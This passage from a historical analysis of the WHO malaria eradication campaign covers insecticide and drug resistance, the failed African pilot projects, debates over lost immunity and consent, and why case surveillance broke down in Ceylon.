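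Their reasoning about control was sound. A health service that sprays DDT indefinitely keeps selecting for resistance, and will probably end up with mosquitoes it can't kill. If a country eliminates the parasite first, it no longer needs DDT, and resistant mosquitoes are only a nuisance because they have no parasites to carry. Greece fits this argument, because it eliminated malaria even though resistance had already appeared.

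The plan's weakness was its timetable, which left almost no allowance for delay. It gave a country five to eight years from preparation to the end of the search for cases. India and Ceylon launched their eradication campaigns in 1958, so they would finish between 1963 and 1966, about when DDT might stop working on Russell's estimate. That estimate also ran from mosquitoes' first exposure to DDT, which in Ceylon came more than ten years before the eradication campaign. When WHO decided in 1962 that many countries, mainly in Africa, should first build up their health services, it was in effect telling them to start after DDT might already have stopped working. Those countries did need the health services, but the plan depended on speed and had little to offer countries that could not move quickly.

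Russell's estimate was too pessimistic for some places, including Ceylon, which had few cases in 1963. Fear of resistance nevertheless affected policy there long before anyone found a resistant mosquito on the island. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* states that Ceylon progressively cut back its early spraying after transmission stopped in the wetter zones, partly because of reports of resistance in other countries. This did no obvious harm at the time, and recorded cases fell from more than 10,000 in 1957 to 1,037 in 1958.

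The argument for haste also included no plan for a campaign that ran late. If a country still had malaria after eight years of spraying every house, its mosquitoes would have been under strong selection for resistance all that time, and the country would need another insecticide. Candau warned in the same statement that residual insecticides, "powerful weapons though they be", were not the final answer. But WHO set up a programme to coordinate the development of new insecticides only as problems became more widely recognised during the 1960s.

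### Chloroquine

Malaria parasites can evolve resistance much as mosquitoes do. A full dose of an effective drug kills nearly all of them, but too small a dose kills the most sensitive and leaves those that tolerate the drug a little better. In the late 1950s doctors in Venezuela and Thailand reported that chloroquine, the main antimalarial, had failed to cure some patients. Researchers confirmed in 1960 that *falciparum* parasites could be resistant to chloroquine.

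Some health services were giving chloroquine in a way that made low doses likely. In 1952 Brazil began trying it in table salt, a method named after its promoter, Pinotti. Because everyone eats salt, this could in principle treat people in places that spray teams found hard to reach. But each person's dose depended on how much salt they ate, and children ate little.

WHO tested medicated salt in West New Guinea in 1959. The salt first contained pyrimethamine, and substantial resistance was reported within three and a half months. The organisers then mixed chloroquine into the remaining stock, enough to give an adult about 140 milligrams a week. They looked for chloroquine resistance and found none, but the salt had no effect on malaria. On the Cambodian-Thai border, a project that began in 1960 distributed 77 tons of pyrimethamine salt to about 20,000 people in two years, and pyrimethamine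 resistance became widespread there too.

The clearest case against chloroquine in salt comes from Guyana. From 1961 to 1965 the government made the treated salt compulsory in an area with 48,500 inhabitants. It sold badly, partly because it gave people a rash they called "salt itch". In 1962 doctors found the first resistant infections in the area where people used the least of it, as one would expect if low doses were the problem. Within months resistant parasites had replaced all the others. *Falciparum* malaria declined only after the authorities went back to spraying DDT.

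Medicated salt can therefore speed up the spread of drug resistance, but this doesn't show that it started the spread of chloroquine resistance. Resistance was reported in Venezuela and Thailand before the salt projects in Guyana and on the Cambodian border. Brazil's trials were early enough to have contributed in South America, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did. Patients who stopped taking their tablets once they felt better could have had the same effect.

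The programme's managers gave little weight to the news of chloroquine resistance in 1960 because they still expected spraying to interrupt transmission. They had at first considered drugs unnecessary, even as a supplement to DDT. Their lack of concern was reasonable on their assumptions. An untreated *falciparum* infection lasts about a year at most, so if mosquitoes stopped transmitting parasites for four years, the resistant parasites would disappear along with the rest.

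The assumption failed where drugs mattered most. The length of an infection made a large difference in districts where spraying had reduced malaria without stopping it, or where surveillance workers were trying to cure the last few carriers. If treatment shortens infections from 200 days to 20, Macdonald's formula gives a tenfold fall in R0, the same as removing nine mosquitoes in ten. That gain disappears if the drug doesn't work. Candau's reasoning about DDT would also have applied to chloroquine, which the world had a limited time to use. But the large effort to find replacements came from outside the programme. Nájera and colleagues trace it to the US Army, which began intensive malaria research in the second half of the 1960s, as resistance spread in Southeast Asia and more American soldiers went to Vietnam.

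### Rising costs and the story of the ban

Resistance usually raised the cost of spraying before it made spraying useless. Partly resistant mosquitoes may die on a freshly sprayed wall but survive on one sprayed five months earlier. A malaria service can then spray twice as often, which nearly doubles its bill for insecticide, lorries and wages, or switch to another insecticide, though most cost more than DDT. Sri Lanka switched to malathion in 1975, and *Multiple insecticide resistance mechanisms involving metabolic changes and insensitive target sites* reports that the country later moved to a third group of insecticides, the pyrethroids, after mosquitoes became resistant to malathion as well. DDT had become more expensive even before the programme began, because farmers and householders also wanted it.

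Resistance raised the cost of control as well as eradication, so in principle it made completing eradication more worthwhile. But a government that had budgeted for five years needed the extra money immediately. A campaign could also run short of DDT for reasons unrelated to resistance, as India's did in 1965–1966 after American supplies ended.

The World Health Assembly gave up the goal of rapid worldwide eradication in July 1969, and the United States did not ban the use of DDT in agriculture until 1972. These dates rule out the popular explanation that the programme failed because environmentalists had DDT banned after Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962. Carson never called for an outright ban, and American use of DDT had already peaked in 1959. Sri Lanka went on spraying DDT in houses until the mid-1970s, and the international treaty that restricts it took effect only in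 2004 and still allows its use against malaria. *DDT myth*, a rebuttal of the claim, says that DDT's production and use for malaria control have never stopped, and attributes their decline to rising costs and resistance.

A weaker form of the claim is partly true, but only for the years after the programme. Sri Lanka gave up DDT in 1975 because of environmental concerns as well as resistance, and such concerns contributed to the decline of spraying elsewhere. Even then, it matters what a ban covers, because a malariologist worried about resistance had good reason to welcome a ban on spraying crops with DDT.

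### Resistance in 2025 and 2026

Most mosquito nets now carry pyrethroids, which act on the same sodium channels as DDT. One group of mutations, called *kdr* for "knock-down resistance", protects mosquitoes against both. Resistance to DDT has therefore appeared even in countries with no history of using it. According to WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025*, 48 of the 53 countries that monitored pyrethroid resistance between 2020 and 2024 confirmed it.

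Manufacturers have responded by adding a second insecticide to some nets and PBO, a chemical that blocks the enzymes mosquitoes use to break down pyrethroids, to others. These two types made up 10 percent of nets shipped to sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 and 84 percent in 2024. Meanwhile, *Anopheles stephensi*, a mosquito that thrives in cities and resists many common insecticides, has reached nine African countries.

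Artemisinin-based combinations replaced chloroquine and its successor, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, after both had failed. Artemisinin clears parasites from the blood quickly, and a second drug kills those that remain. Artemisinin clears partially resistant parasites more slowly, which leaves more for the second drug to kill. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) lists four African countries where studies have confirmed partial resistance: Eritrea, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania. Researchers suspect it in four more.

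The most detailed maps are in *Mapping the prevalence of molecular markers of Plasmodium falciparum artemisinin partial resistance* (Wernsman Young, Meier-Scherling and colleagues, 2025), a study of 185,099 samples from 47 African countries that appeared in a journal in 2026. Interia's Polish news report *To może zmienić walkę z malarią. Kluczowy lek traci skuteczność* gives the study's starkest estimate, that the share of parasites in northern Rwanda with signs of partial resistance rose from under 1 percent in 2012 to a predicted 62 percent in 2024. Imperial College London's *Artemisinin resistance rising in East Africa* quotes a description of artemisinin drugs as "a victim of their own success", because their widespread use has helped resistance to spread.

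By contrast, the established genetic markers of artemisinin resistance are rare in southern Africa, although *Geographical Variation in Antimalarial Drug Resistance Marker Prevalence* finds a suspected marker in more than 30 percent of samples from eastern Namibia and two provinces of Zambia. In West Africa, researchers have found the established markers only sporadically. Yet *Spatio-temporal trends of the prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum antimalarial drug resistance markers* lists trials in Mali, Burkina Faso, Nigeria and Niger in which artemether-lumefantrine, the most widely used combination, cured fewer than 90 percent of patients. The established markers can hardly explain these failures, so there must be other causes.

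Researchers in Uganda examined parasites from more than 150 patients whose treatment had failed, and found five mutations in a gene called PX1 that nobody had previously linked to drug resistance. In laboratory tests, these mutations made parasites several times more resistant to both artemisinin and lumefantrine. Gazeta.Ru's *В Уганде нашли ранее неизвестную форму малярии, устойчивую к лекарствам* (2026) reports that the mutations appeared in the mid-2000s, which would mean they spread unnoticed for nearly twenty years, and that they now occur in about half the parasites studied in some parts of the country.

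Chloroquine resistance has lasted longest where people still take chloroquine. The main marker of resistance has almost vanished from most of the sampled districts in southern Africa. In Ethiopia, doctors still give the drug for *vivax* malaria, and allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Growing Malaria Drug Resistance Posing Threat to Frontline Treatment* reports resistance markers in 61 percent of *falciparum* samples. The researchers think *vivax* treatment partly explains this, since both parasites circulate in the same places.

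New drugs are on the way, including ganaplacide–lumefantrine, which WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) describes as the first combination without artemisinin. Countries have also made progress against parasites that were already resistant. Partial resistance to artemisinin first appeared in Southeast Asia and spread widely there over two decades, and *Understanding the global rise of artemisinin resistance* concludes that it hindered elimination. Even so, locally acquired *falciparum* cases in the Mekong countries fell by 89 percent between 2015 and 2024.

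## Why most of tropical Africa was left out

Resistance took years to develop, but in much of tropical Africa spraying failed to stop malaria even while DDT still killed the local mosquitoes. WHO had partly expected this. At the 1955 Assembly, Paul Russell argued for worldwide eradication but conceded that nobody had yet cleared malaria from a large area of Africa by WHO's methods, so no one could confidently plan for whole countries there. In January 1957 Francisco Cambournac, WHO's regional director for Africa, spoke of the region's "temporary exclusion" from the eradication plans, according to Litsios (2015) in *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa during the early years*.

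WHO's position then wavered. Its assistant director-general, Prince Mohan Kaul, told the 1960 Assembly that Africa's prospects looked much more hopeful. A year later he said that African countries had to develop their health services before they could start eradication. Litsios quotes African governments' unhappy response. Cameroon's delegate pointed out in 1962 that this preparation would probably take years, and that a country that completed it would still have to wait for its neighbours.

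Some historians dispute that Africa was left out. *Rebounding Malaria and the failures of eradication in Zanzibar* (Graboyes and Meta, 2022) counts at least 24 official eradication efforts in at least 21 African countries between 1959 and 1968. WHO called many of them pilots or experiments, but they often had good funding and leaders who expected to succeed. Still, the best-documented projects covered islands, towns and districts, and WHO never launched a region-wide campaign.

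### Mosquitoes that live long and prefer people

*Anopheles gambiae*, the mosquito that Soper's men had cleared from Brazil, is native to tropical Africa. It strongly prefers human blood and often lives long enough for the parasite to mature. Both traits greatly increase transmission in Macdonald's formula. A mosquito that takes half its meals from cattle transmits a quarter as much malaria as one that feeds only on people, because the formula squares the rate at which a mosquito bites people.

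If the example village has four mosquitoes per person instead of two, and 95% of them survive each day instead of 90%, R0 rises from 30 to about 210.

Across the middle of the continent, two rainy seasons a year and high humidity keep mosquitoes breeding, so in many areas people catch malaria all year round. The deadly *falciparum* parasite causes most infections. The region also had fewer roads for spray teams and fewer clinics for sick people than most other regions.

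### The mosquitoes that spraying misses

Suppose a share f of the mosquitoes rest outdoors after biting and so never touch a sprayed wall. Even if spraying kills all the others at once, these go on transmitting malaria, so each case still causes roughly f × R0 new ones, or more if some of the others survive. The table shows the results for an f of 5 percent.

| R0 before spraying | New cases per case if 5% of mosquitoes avoid walls | Share that must avoid walls for malaria to persist |
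|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 3.3% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.5% |

A spraying campaign that works perfectly on 95 percent of mosquitoes quickly eliminates malaria where R0 is 5. Where R0 is 200, the same campaign leaves each case causing ten more. People might not notice much difference, because in the simplest version of the model, which ignores immunity, reducing R0 from 200 to 10 lowers the share of people infected at any time only from about 98 percent to about 70 percent.

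The calculation assumes that the same mosquitoes avoid the walls every time. If they all rest outdoors on some nights and indoors on others, most will eventually pick up the insecticide, and spraying works much better. Planners therefore needed to know how the mosquitoes behaved in each place, but they lacked this information for most of Africa.

### The pilot projects

Several experts at a 1950 WHO conference on African malaria in Kampala, Uganda, insisted on a field trial that would measure people's health before and after spraying. This became the Pare-Taveta scheme of 1954–1959, on the border of Kenya and Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania). *Sixty years trying to define the malaria burden in Africa* reports that three years of house spraying reduced the share of people carrying parasites from 60 percent to 5 percent, and that deaths among infants and children under five fell by half.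 *Malaria in school-age children in Africa* reports that the share carrying parasites fell from 73 percent to 7 percent among children aged five to nine, and from 62 percent to 4 percent among those aged ten to fourteen.

But transmission never stopped. After the spraying ended, malaria returned to its old level within three years, and child mortality went back up with it.

The trial near Bobo-Dioulasso, in what is now Burkina Faso, was much less encouraging. Researchers examined 14,168 blood samples there between 1953 and 1957. *Lessons from the Malaria Vector Control Program Based on Indoors Residual Spraying* reports that DDT cut the rate at which the two main vectors infected people by at least 99.8 percent. Yet about 48 percent of people in the sprayed villages still carried parasites, compared with 61 percent in unsprayed ones. The surveys did not all cover the same years, so the comparison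 is rough, but the difference in infection was far smaller than the drop in transmission would suggest. DDT irritated the mosquitoes, and more of them bit outdoors. If the researchers measured transmission mainly inside houses, they would have missed much of what remained. Dieldrin worked perfectly against one of the two vectors, *Anopheles funestus*, but hardly at all against the other, *Anopheles gambiae*.

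In Cameroon, teams sprayed the capital, Yaoundé, and the northern city of Maroua with the insecticides DDT, dieldrin and HCH, according to *Review of malaria situation in Cameroon*. Early reports from Yaoundé described "excellent results", but after spraying there stopped in 1960, the mosquitoes recovered completely and malaria increased.

An American-led campaign in Liberia's capital, Monrovia, cut admissions to the public hospital by about 95 percent between 1945 and 1947. The campaign lost 80 percent of its budget in 1948, and by 1950 an assessment found that the remaining measures no longer affected transmission. In 1953, WHO and UNICEF began a pilot in central Liberia to test whether malaria could be eradicated in Africa. Malaria there worsened rapidly after WHO withdrew in 1961.

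Cohen and colleagues, who reviewed these returns of malaria, note that organisers in Africa often halted spraying on purpose because they had planned a short experiment. The returns therefore do not show that the insecticides had stopped working. The pilots showed that spraying could prevent a great deal of illness and death while it continued, but not that any of these countries could stop spraying without malaria returning.

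Researchers therefore tried attacking the parasite as well as the mosquito. From 1959 a project in northern Kigezi, a Ugandan resettlement area of about 50,000 people, combined three yearly rounds of DDT with three rounds of chloroquine and pyrimethamine for the whole population. According to *The past, present and future use of epidemiological intelligence*, the organisers extended the project to the entire district. *Global malaria eradication and the importance of Plasmodium falciparum epidemiology in Africa* concludes that such combinations did far better than spraying alone in the African trials, but did not always interrupt transmission either.

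### Zanzibar

Zanzibar seemed a better prospect than the mainland because it was small and surrounded by sea. WHO began work there in June 1957 with the stated aim of complete eradication. From 1958, its teams set out to spray every building twice a year with dieldrin or DDT. The share of people carrying parasites fell from 76 percent in 1957 to less than 5 percent in 1967.

That would have been a good result for a control programme, but WHO's own experts had given up on elimination years earlier. Graboyes and Meta found in the archives a 1963 assessment of the project as "a considerable embarrassment to the Organization". Teams sprayed at the wrong times, had poor morale, and never covered every building twice a year as planned. Zanzibar is therefore weak evidence on whether well-executed spraying could have ended transmission in tropical Africa, but it shows how hard such spraying was to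 carry out, even on an island.

In 1967 a WHO expert warned that "precipitate withdrawal of spraying could have serious consequences" in Zanzibar. He proposed cutting spraying from two rounds a year to one, watching infection rates, and providing drugs for those who tested positive. Nobody seems to have followed this plan, and the project ended in 1968. Cohen and colleagues blame Sheikh Karume, Zanzibar's leader after the 1964 revolution, who reportedly suspended the project because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof". Zanzibaris who spoke to Graboyes and Meta remembered a political quarrel, and a retired doctor said the government had expelled the foreigners as spies.

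By 1973, 54 percent of people on Unguja, the main island, carried parasites. WHO experts who visited the following year reported epidemics with many deaths in all age groups. They presumed that people had lost their immunity during the years of low transmission.

It is less certain whether malaria became worse than it had been before the project. Cohen and colleagues distinguish a resurgence, in which malaria returns towards its old level, from a "rebound", a hypothetical rise above that level among people who have lost their immunity. Graboyes and Meta argue that malaria in Zanzibar did rise above its old level. They put infection at 52 to 69 percent before the campaign and 78 percent in 1983. But if the earlier figure was 76 percent, as Cohen and colleagues report, malaria had only returned to about its old level.

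The data can't settle this. Infection reportedly fell back to about 50 percent in 1984. Such a steep drop in one year suggests that the surveys differed in place, season or method, although an American-funded control project also began that year. A senior malaria official told Graboyes and Meta that staff had burned the local records when the malaria agency moved offices. Infection rates are also a poor measure of the harm from lost immunity, because the same infection is more dangerous to an adult who has lost that protection. The harm would show up in deaths, for which nobody has reliable figures.

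### Garki

WHO and the Nigerian government ran the most thorough test from 1969 to 1976, too late to save the programme, in Garki, a district of dry savanna in northern Nigeria. *The Garki project* (Molineaux and Gramiccia, 1980) reports on the work, including studies of mosquitoes, blood tests and a new mathematical model of transmission.

The researchers first measured malaria without intervening. *Introduction*, an overview of work on sterilising African malaria mosquitoes, summarises the findings. In some villages, mosquitoes' capacity to transmit malaria reached about 200 times the level at which transmission would stop, or an R0 of about 200. In one village, people received 132 infectious bites each during a six-month rainy season, or about five a week.

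They then compared three treatments. Some villages received seven rounds of spraying with propoxur, an insecticide unrelated to DDT. *Setting the scene and generating evidence for malaria elimination in Southern Mozambique* reports that a second group received the same spraying plus nine rounds of sulfalene-pyrimethamine, a drug combination given to the whole population, and a third received the spraying plus 23 rounds of the drugs. Over about two years, 23 rounds meant treating everyone nearly once a month.

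Spraying reduced the mosquitoes' capacity to transmit by 90 percent, but new infections fell by only 25 percent. Cutting 132 infectious bites in a season by 90 percent would still leave 13, enough to infect most people at least once. The result was poor mainly because many mosquitoes rested outdoors after feeding. The researchers did not think that mosquitoes or people arriving from unsprayed villages had made much difference.

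The drugs helped considerably. Cohen and colleagues report that the share of people infected fell from around 50 percent to below 5 percent, which spraying alone could hardly have achieved here. But transmission continued, and infections quickly returned to about their old level once the project ended.

Garki is the strongest evidence that the programme's failure in Africa had causes beyond money and management. Few governments could have afforded to treat every villager each month, and even that was not enough. But Garki had some of the most intense transmission anywhere, so its results don't show that elimination was impossible across the whole continent. A more recent project in Magude, a district of southern Mozambique, combined spraying, insecticide-treated nets and two rounds of mass treatment a year. *A multiphase program for malaria elimination in southern Mozambique (the Magude project)*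 reports that the share of people infected fell by 85 percent and that the combination came close to interrupting transmission. Transmission continued even though the project had tools that weren't available in the 1950s.

### The dispute over lost immunity

In places like Garki, malaria kills mainly small children. Survivors acquire an immunity that lets them carry parasites without falling seriously ill, but it is still unclear how quickly this immunity fades once infections stop. *Measuring changes in transmission of neglected tropical diseases, malaria, and enteric pathogens*, a later analysis of antibodies from Garki, shows that children in the treated villages developed antibodies more slowly than children elsewhere.

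Some malariologists concluded that it was better to leave malaria alone. Donald Bagster Wilson, who worked in Africa for thirty years, wrote in 1938 that health services should take no control measures for infants in the most malarious areas, because the survivors would otherwise lack an immunity that was "so valuable an asset in later life". Others argued only that nobody should take away people's immunity without being able to protect them indefinitely.

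Russell had no patience with this view. After hearing Wilson speak in Washington in 1948, he wrote in his diary that he found it unbelievable that Wilson was still talking about Africans' natural immunity. Litsios, writing much later, thinks those who held the older view disregarded the illness and death they accepted among African children.

Both men took part in the Kampala conference of 1950, which recommended controlling malaria by modern methods as soon as feasible, however intense transmission was, and "without awaiting the outcome of further experiments". Dobson, Malowany and Snow caution in *Malaria control in East Africa* that this wording reflects only one side of the argument at the conference. The conference also advised that the more malarious an area was, the more it needed an organisation able to continue the work until it could be relaxed without risking an outbreak. This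 partly answered the objectors, but only if someone paid for such an organisation.

Wilson's position is hard to defend after Pare-Taveta. If spraying halves the deaths of small children, withholding it means accepting those preventable deaths every year in exchange for the immunity of the survivors. The limited argument is stronger and depends on what happens when protection ends. At Pare-Taveta child mortality returned to its earlier level, and if that was the only harm, the children saved in the meantime were a clear gain. If older children and adults also died in large numbers, as the 1974 report from Zanzibar suggests, their deaths could offset much or all of that gain. The available figures are not enough to calculate the net effect.

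*Resurgent and delayed malaria* argues that illness and deaths need not surge after a campaign if people have gained much better access to diagnosis and effective drugs in the meantime, and keep it. The villages that lost their spray teams in the 1960s had seldom seen such improvements.

### What people were told

When Taveta's governing council heard that the scheme would end abruptly, it called this "morally wrong" because people would have to suffer the consequences unaided.

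Graboyes and Meta develop this complaint into an ethical argument. They argue that organisers should tell communities about the risk of rebound before a campaign begins, since people can't give informed consent to a risk they have never heard of. They also argue that donors should fund malaria work for more than a few years at a time, because short-term funding creates the conditions for a rebound.

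They found no evidence that any malaria campaign in Zanzibar over the past century had openly discussed the risk. None of the 62 people without malaria training whom they interviewed between 2017 and 2021 knew the term "rebound malaria", though those old enough remembered the 1970s and 1980s as years of terrible illness. Foreign experts told them the idea was unimportant or too complicated to explain, a view they call paternalistic. The evidence about experts is thin because it comes from five informal interviews, and the Zanzibaris interviewed were not a random sample. But the archives support the central point that WHO's staff understood the risk in 1967 and that nobody argued the organisation would owe the islanders anything after it left.

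Consent is harder to apply to spraying than to a drug trial. A family that refuses to have its house sprayed will still lose immunity if its neighbours accept, because it will be exposed to less malaria. The decision has to be collective, and in colonial Africa few people had a say in such decisions. An honest warning might also lead some communities to refuse measures that would save their children, but that seems a reason to explain the benefits as carefully as the risks, not to withhold the warning. The argument about funding is probably more important, because consent does not make people any less ill when the money runs out.

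### What Africa could have tried instead

Litsios argues that the approaches WHO turned to after the programme collapsed had been available all along. The Bandoeng conference of 1937 had called for free quinine and "persistence rather than perfection", and suggested that farmers could stock water with fish, shade breeding places or flush small streams. It also asked for research into practical mosquito nets for the rural tropics.

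Africa had some experience of its own with malaria control. Mass treatment with quinine ended an epidemic in Ruanda-Urundi (now Rwanda and Burundi) in 1934–1935, and post offices in the Gold Coast (now Ghana) sold quinine at cost. Marshall Barber, a Rockefeller malariologist, proposed in 1946 that schools keep mosquito larvae in a jar on the windowsill so that children could watch them develop. He thought a vast proportion of malaria would disappear if people understood how mosquitoes carried it.

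Litsios imagines how the programme could have started differently in Africa. WHO would have mapped how intense malaria was across the continent and studied *Anopheles gambiae*, which researchers already suspected was several species. It would have brought in anthropologists, whom colonial governments and even WHO's African office already valued, and helped each community develop measures it wanted and could carry out itself. The United States would have had to invest in Africa as it did elsewhere. Litsios admits nobody can know how well this would have worked, but thinks it would at least have left a better-informed public and more experienced health workers.

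Using fish and shade against mosquitoes would not have ended malaria where R0 was 200, and Barber's hopes for education look far too high. The case for treatment is much stronger. A child who receives an effective drug in time survives and can still develop immunity, so treating the sick avoided the dilemma that had divided the Kampala conference. It risked drug resistance, because people who buy a few tablets at a post office may take too little. But it did not depend on reaching every house, and it would not have left villages worse off if the money ran out.

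WHO eventually held a conference in Brazzaville in 1972 on malaria in countries where eradication was impracticable. It found that knowledge of what was technically feasible had "changed little" since the large campaigns began. It recommended pilot studies on encouraging villagers to control malaria themselves. The 1937 Bandoeng conference had already proposed enlisting villagers' help.

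## Finding the last cases where health services were weak

Outside tropical Africa, many countries reached the point where they could stop spraying. Health workers then had to find and cure each infected person before mosquitoes passed the parasite on. When the programme began, malariologists had years of experience with DDT, but according to Nájera and colleagues, nobody had a clear idea of how to organise the search for the last cases.

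Yukich and Chitnis (2017), in *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination*, used a computer model of *falciparum* malaria to study when a health service can withdraw protection against mosquitoes (bed nets, in their simulations) without a resurgence. They found few such situations, all in places where people had received few infectious bites even before the campaign, the campaign had eliminated malaria or nearly so, and health workers found and treated most new cases. The model leaves out growing wealth and better housing, which may be why its results are more pessimistic than the record of the 50 successful countries that Smith and colleagues reviewed.

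### What surveillance took in a village

In active case detection, a surveillance worker walked a fixed round of houses and asked at each one whether anyone had a fever or had recently had one. If so, he pricked that person's finger, smeared the blood on a glass slide, and recorded the name, house and date. A laboratory technician stained the slide and searched it for parasites under a microscope. If she found any, someone had to return to the house with drugs, test the family and neighbours, and work out where the patient had caught malaria. In passive case detection, clinics took slides from feverish patients who came in for treatment.

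Finding the last cases needed a large staff. *Epidemiological data concerning one year of a malaria surveillance pilot project* (Wolfe, 1964) described a scheme in Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) that began in January 1961. The countryside was thinly populated, and a visitor making monthly rounds could cover only about 3,500 people. At that rate, a million people would need nearly 290 visitors, as well as supervisors, transport and laboratories.

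If the visitors and clinics test a tenth of those million people each year, and a technician can read 50 slides on each of 250 working days, the laboratories need eight technicians. Once malaria is down to one case per 10,000 people, each technician finds about one infected person a month among a thousand slides, and her attention could easily slip. *Epidemiology of Plasmodium vivax Malaria in India* reports that health workers in India still visit rural houses every two weeks and that laboratories there examine over 100 million slides a year. In 2014 fewer than one slide in a hundred contained parasites.

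Surveillance also had to be fast. In the example village, where R0 without spraying is 30, an untreated carrier causes about 30 new cases over 200 days, or roughly one a week. If a worker visits once a month, a newly infected person waits 15 days on average for the next visit and causes about two new cases before then. Malaria would therefore keep spreading even if the worker found every case. The same arithmetic gives the highest R0 at which surveillance alone can keep malaria from returning.

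| Quality of surveillance, with monthly visits | Highest R0 it can cope with |
|---|---|
| Workers find everyone and treat them the same day | 13 |
| Workers find everyone, but treatment comes ten days later | 8 |
| Workers treat people the same day, but never find one carrier in five | 4 |
| Workers miss one carrier in five and treat the rest ten days later | 3 |

These limits are rough and probably somewhat low, because the calculation ignores the days before a newly infected person can infect mosquitoes, and because a malaria service could respray the houses around a case. Still, the calculation suggests that missed carriers did more damage than slow laboratories, and that mediocre surveillance could protect a country with moderate transmission, while even an excellent service might fail in a hot lowland with abundant mosquitoes.

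### From indicators to rules

In place of the vague "manageable proportions", WHO's Expert Committee gave managers three indicators of when a district could stop spraying every house:

- fewer than 0.5 confirmed cases per 1,000 people a year, in its eighth report, and fewer than 0.1 in its tenth;
- blood tests each year on more than 10 percent of the people in malarious areas;
- parasites in fewer than 5 percent of the slides.

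The second condition was included because a health service that tests nobody finds no malaria. *Measuring malaria endemicity from intense to interrupted transmission* gives the relation between the three figures: cases per 1,000 people equal the percentage of people tested, times the percentage of slides that are positive, divided by ten. A district that tests 10 percent of its people and finds parasites in 5 percent of slides has 5 cases per 1,000, ten times the looser limit. So the third condition added nothing for a district that met the other two.

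The committee insisted that governments also be guided by the experience and capacity of their local services, but Nájera and colleagues report that managers quickly adopted the figures as thresholds for moving from one phase to the next. Managers had thousands of employees and budgets for a fixed number of years, so they probably needed a date for the end of spraying. They could probably also defend a number to their ministers more easily than a judgement about the quality of their surveillance.

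But the number was only as reliable as the surveillance that produced it. Suppose a district has 100,000 people, 5,000 of whom live in forest hamlets that no worker visits. If workers take 10,500 slides from everyone else and find no parasites, the district meets all three conditions, even if malaria is still spreading in the hamlets. A service that searched badly could even qualify sooner than a thorough one, because it found fewer cases.

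The committee tightened the limit from 0.5 to 0.1 because too many districts that met the first one suffered resurgences. A possible reason, according to Yukich and Chitnis, is that programmes overstated their surveillance coverage. A stricter limit gives some margin for that, but it does not help in a hamlet where nobody has taken slides.

Specialists were still working out how to measure malaria as it disappeared. *Problems of epidemiology in malaria eradication* (Yekutiel, 1960) reported that the classical methods had become inadequate and that others were developing new ones. By then more and more countries were approaching or entering the consolidation phase, in which surveillance replaced spraying.

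### Ceylon from 1946 to 1969

Ceylon was in many ways ideal for surveillance. It was an island with a single main vector, and its post office could deliver a blood slide from any village to the central laboratory within 24 hours. The figures below come mainly from WHO's *Sri Lanka free of malaria* (2017) and *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*.

| Year | Malaria | Spraying and surveillance |
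|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 413 cases per 1,000 people | DDT spraying, which began in one area in November 1945, is spreading across the island |
| 1953 | 91,990 cases, or 11 per 1,000 | "Vigilance units" look for cases and mosquitoes |
| 1954–1955 | Cases rise after a cut in spraying | Spray teams return |
| 1958 | 1,037 cases | The eradication campaign starts, with full spraying in the dry zone, where malaria is most common |
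| 1960 | No infections in a survey of a fifth of the island's infants | Full spraying continues in the dry zone |
| 1963 | 17 cases, 11 of them from abroad | In April spraying stops everywhere except around jungle areas |
| 1964 | New cases have appeared within months of the halt | The consolidation phase begins and many spray teams disband |
| 1965–1966 | A gradual rise | Some affected areas have spraying again |
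| 1967 | Outbreaks of *vivax* malaria in two places, then an epidemic | Surveillance has not stopped the rise |
| 1969 | About 538,000 cases | Spray teams are back, and researchers first report DDT resistance |

With about 6.7 million people on the island, the 1946 rate comes to about 2.8 million cases. Sources date the end of spraying to 1963 or 1964, perhaps because the government withdrew the teams in stages. They also differ on the size of the epidemic. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* cites an estimate of 1.5 million cases for 1967–1968, far more than the confirmed total.

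By the committee's rules, Ceylon did not stop too early. More than five million people lived in the region the epidemic later covered, so even if all 17 cases of 1963 had occurred there, the rate would have been about 0.003 per 1,000, roughly a thirtieth of the stricter limit. The infant survey also gave good grounds for confidence because it found no infections. Babies have had only a few months to catch malaria, so an infected infant is a sign of recent transmission.

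Yet the surveillance workers had missed some carriers. WHO blames scattered pockets of infection in the jungle, where some cases went undetected. People also travelled between these areas and the rest of the island. Almost all the infections in the epidemic were *vivax*, a parasite that can lie dormant in the liver, where a blood test cannot detect it, and cause a new attack later. The drug primaquine can clear it from the liver, but at some point the health service shortened the course from 14 days to five. WHO thinks relapses probably caused some of the later peaks.

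The planners also had reason not to rely on a few years with little malaria. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* counts 20 epidemics on the island between 1868 and 1948. The main vector breeds in the pools left when rivers dry up, so epidemics tended to follow droughts. A quiet period between droughts was weak evidence that surveillance could cope with the next drought. Nájera and colleagues criticise the malaria service for ignoring thirty years of knowledge about this cycle.

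They also write that the service failed to react to four years of clear deterioration. It had time to do so. If cases grew steadily from the six local infections of 1963 to 538,000 in 1969, they doubled about every four and a half months. If workers had missed many infections at the start, the real growth was even slower. In the mid-1950s the service had noticed a similar rise and quickly sent the spray teams back, but by 1965 it had fewer teams and less money.

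The deterioration may have been less clear at the time than it is now. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* reports that many cases went unrecorded after spraying stopped, and the service did resume spraying in some places as soon as new cases appeared. Very few documents from the period survive, so nobody can now determine how much of the failure lay in finding cases and how much in acting on them. Cohen and colleagues classify the Ceylon resurgence as one that followed a deliberate weakening of the campaign. That classification is well supported, but they also found that only 45 of the 273 causes that writers had proposed for resurgences around the world rested on detailed analysis.

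Sri Lanka, which finally eliminated malaria in 2012, now tests about 5 percent of its people a year. This is half the minimum the programme required, but the country concentrates on those most likely to be infected. In the last years before elimination, those were mainly soldiers in camps near forests. Staff now investigate most cases within 24 hours. Between 2013 and 2015 they detected 180 people who had caught malaria abroad, and none of these infections spread. Other things had also changed in fifty years, but this record suggests that testing the right people matters more than testing a fixed share of the population.

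### A separate service for one disease

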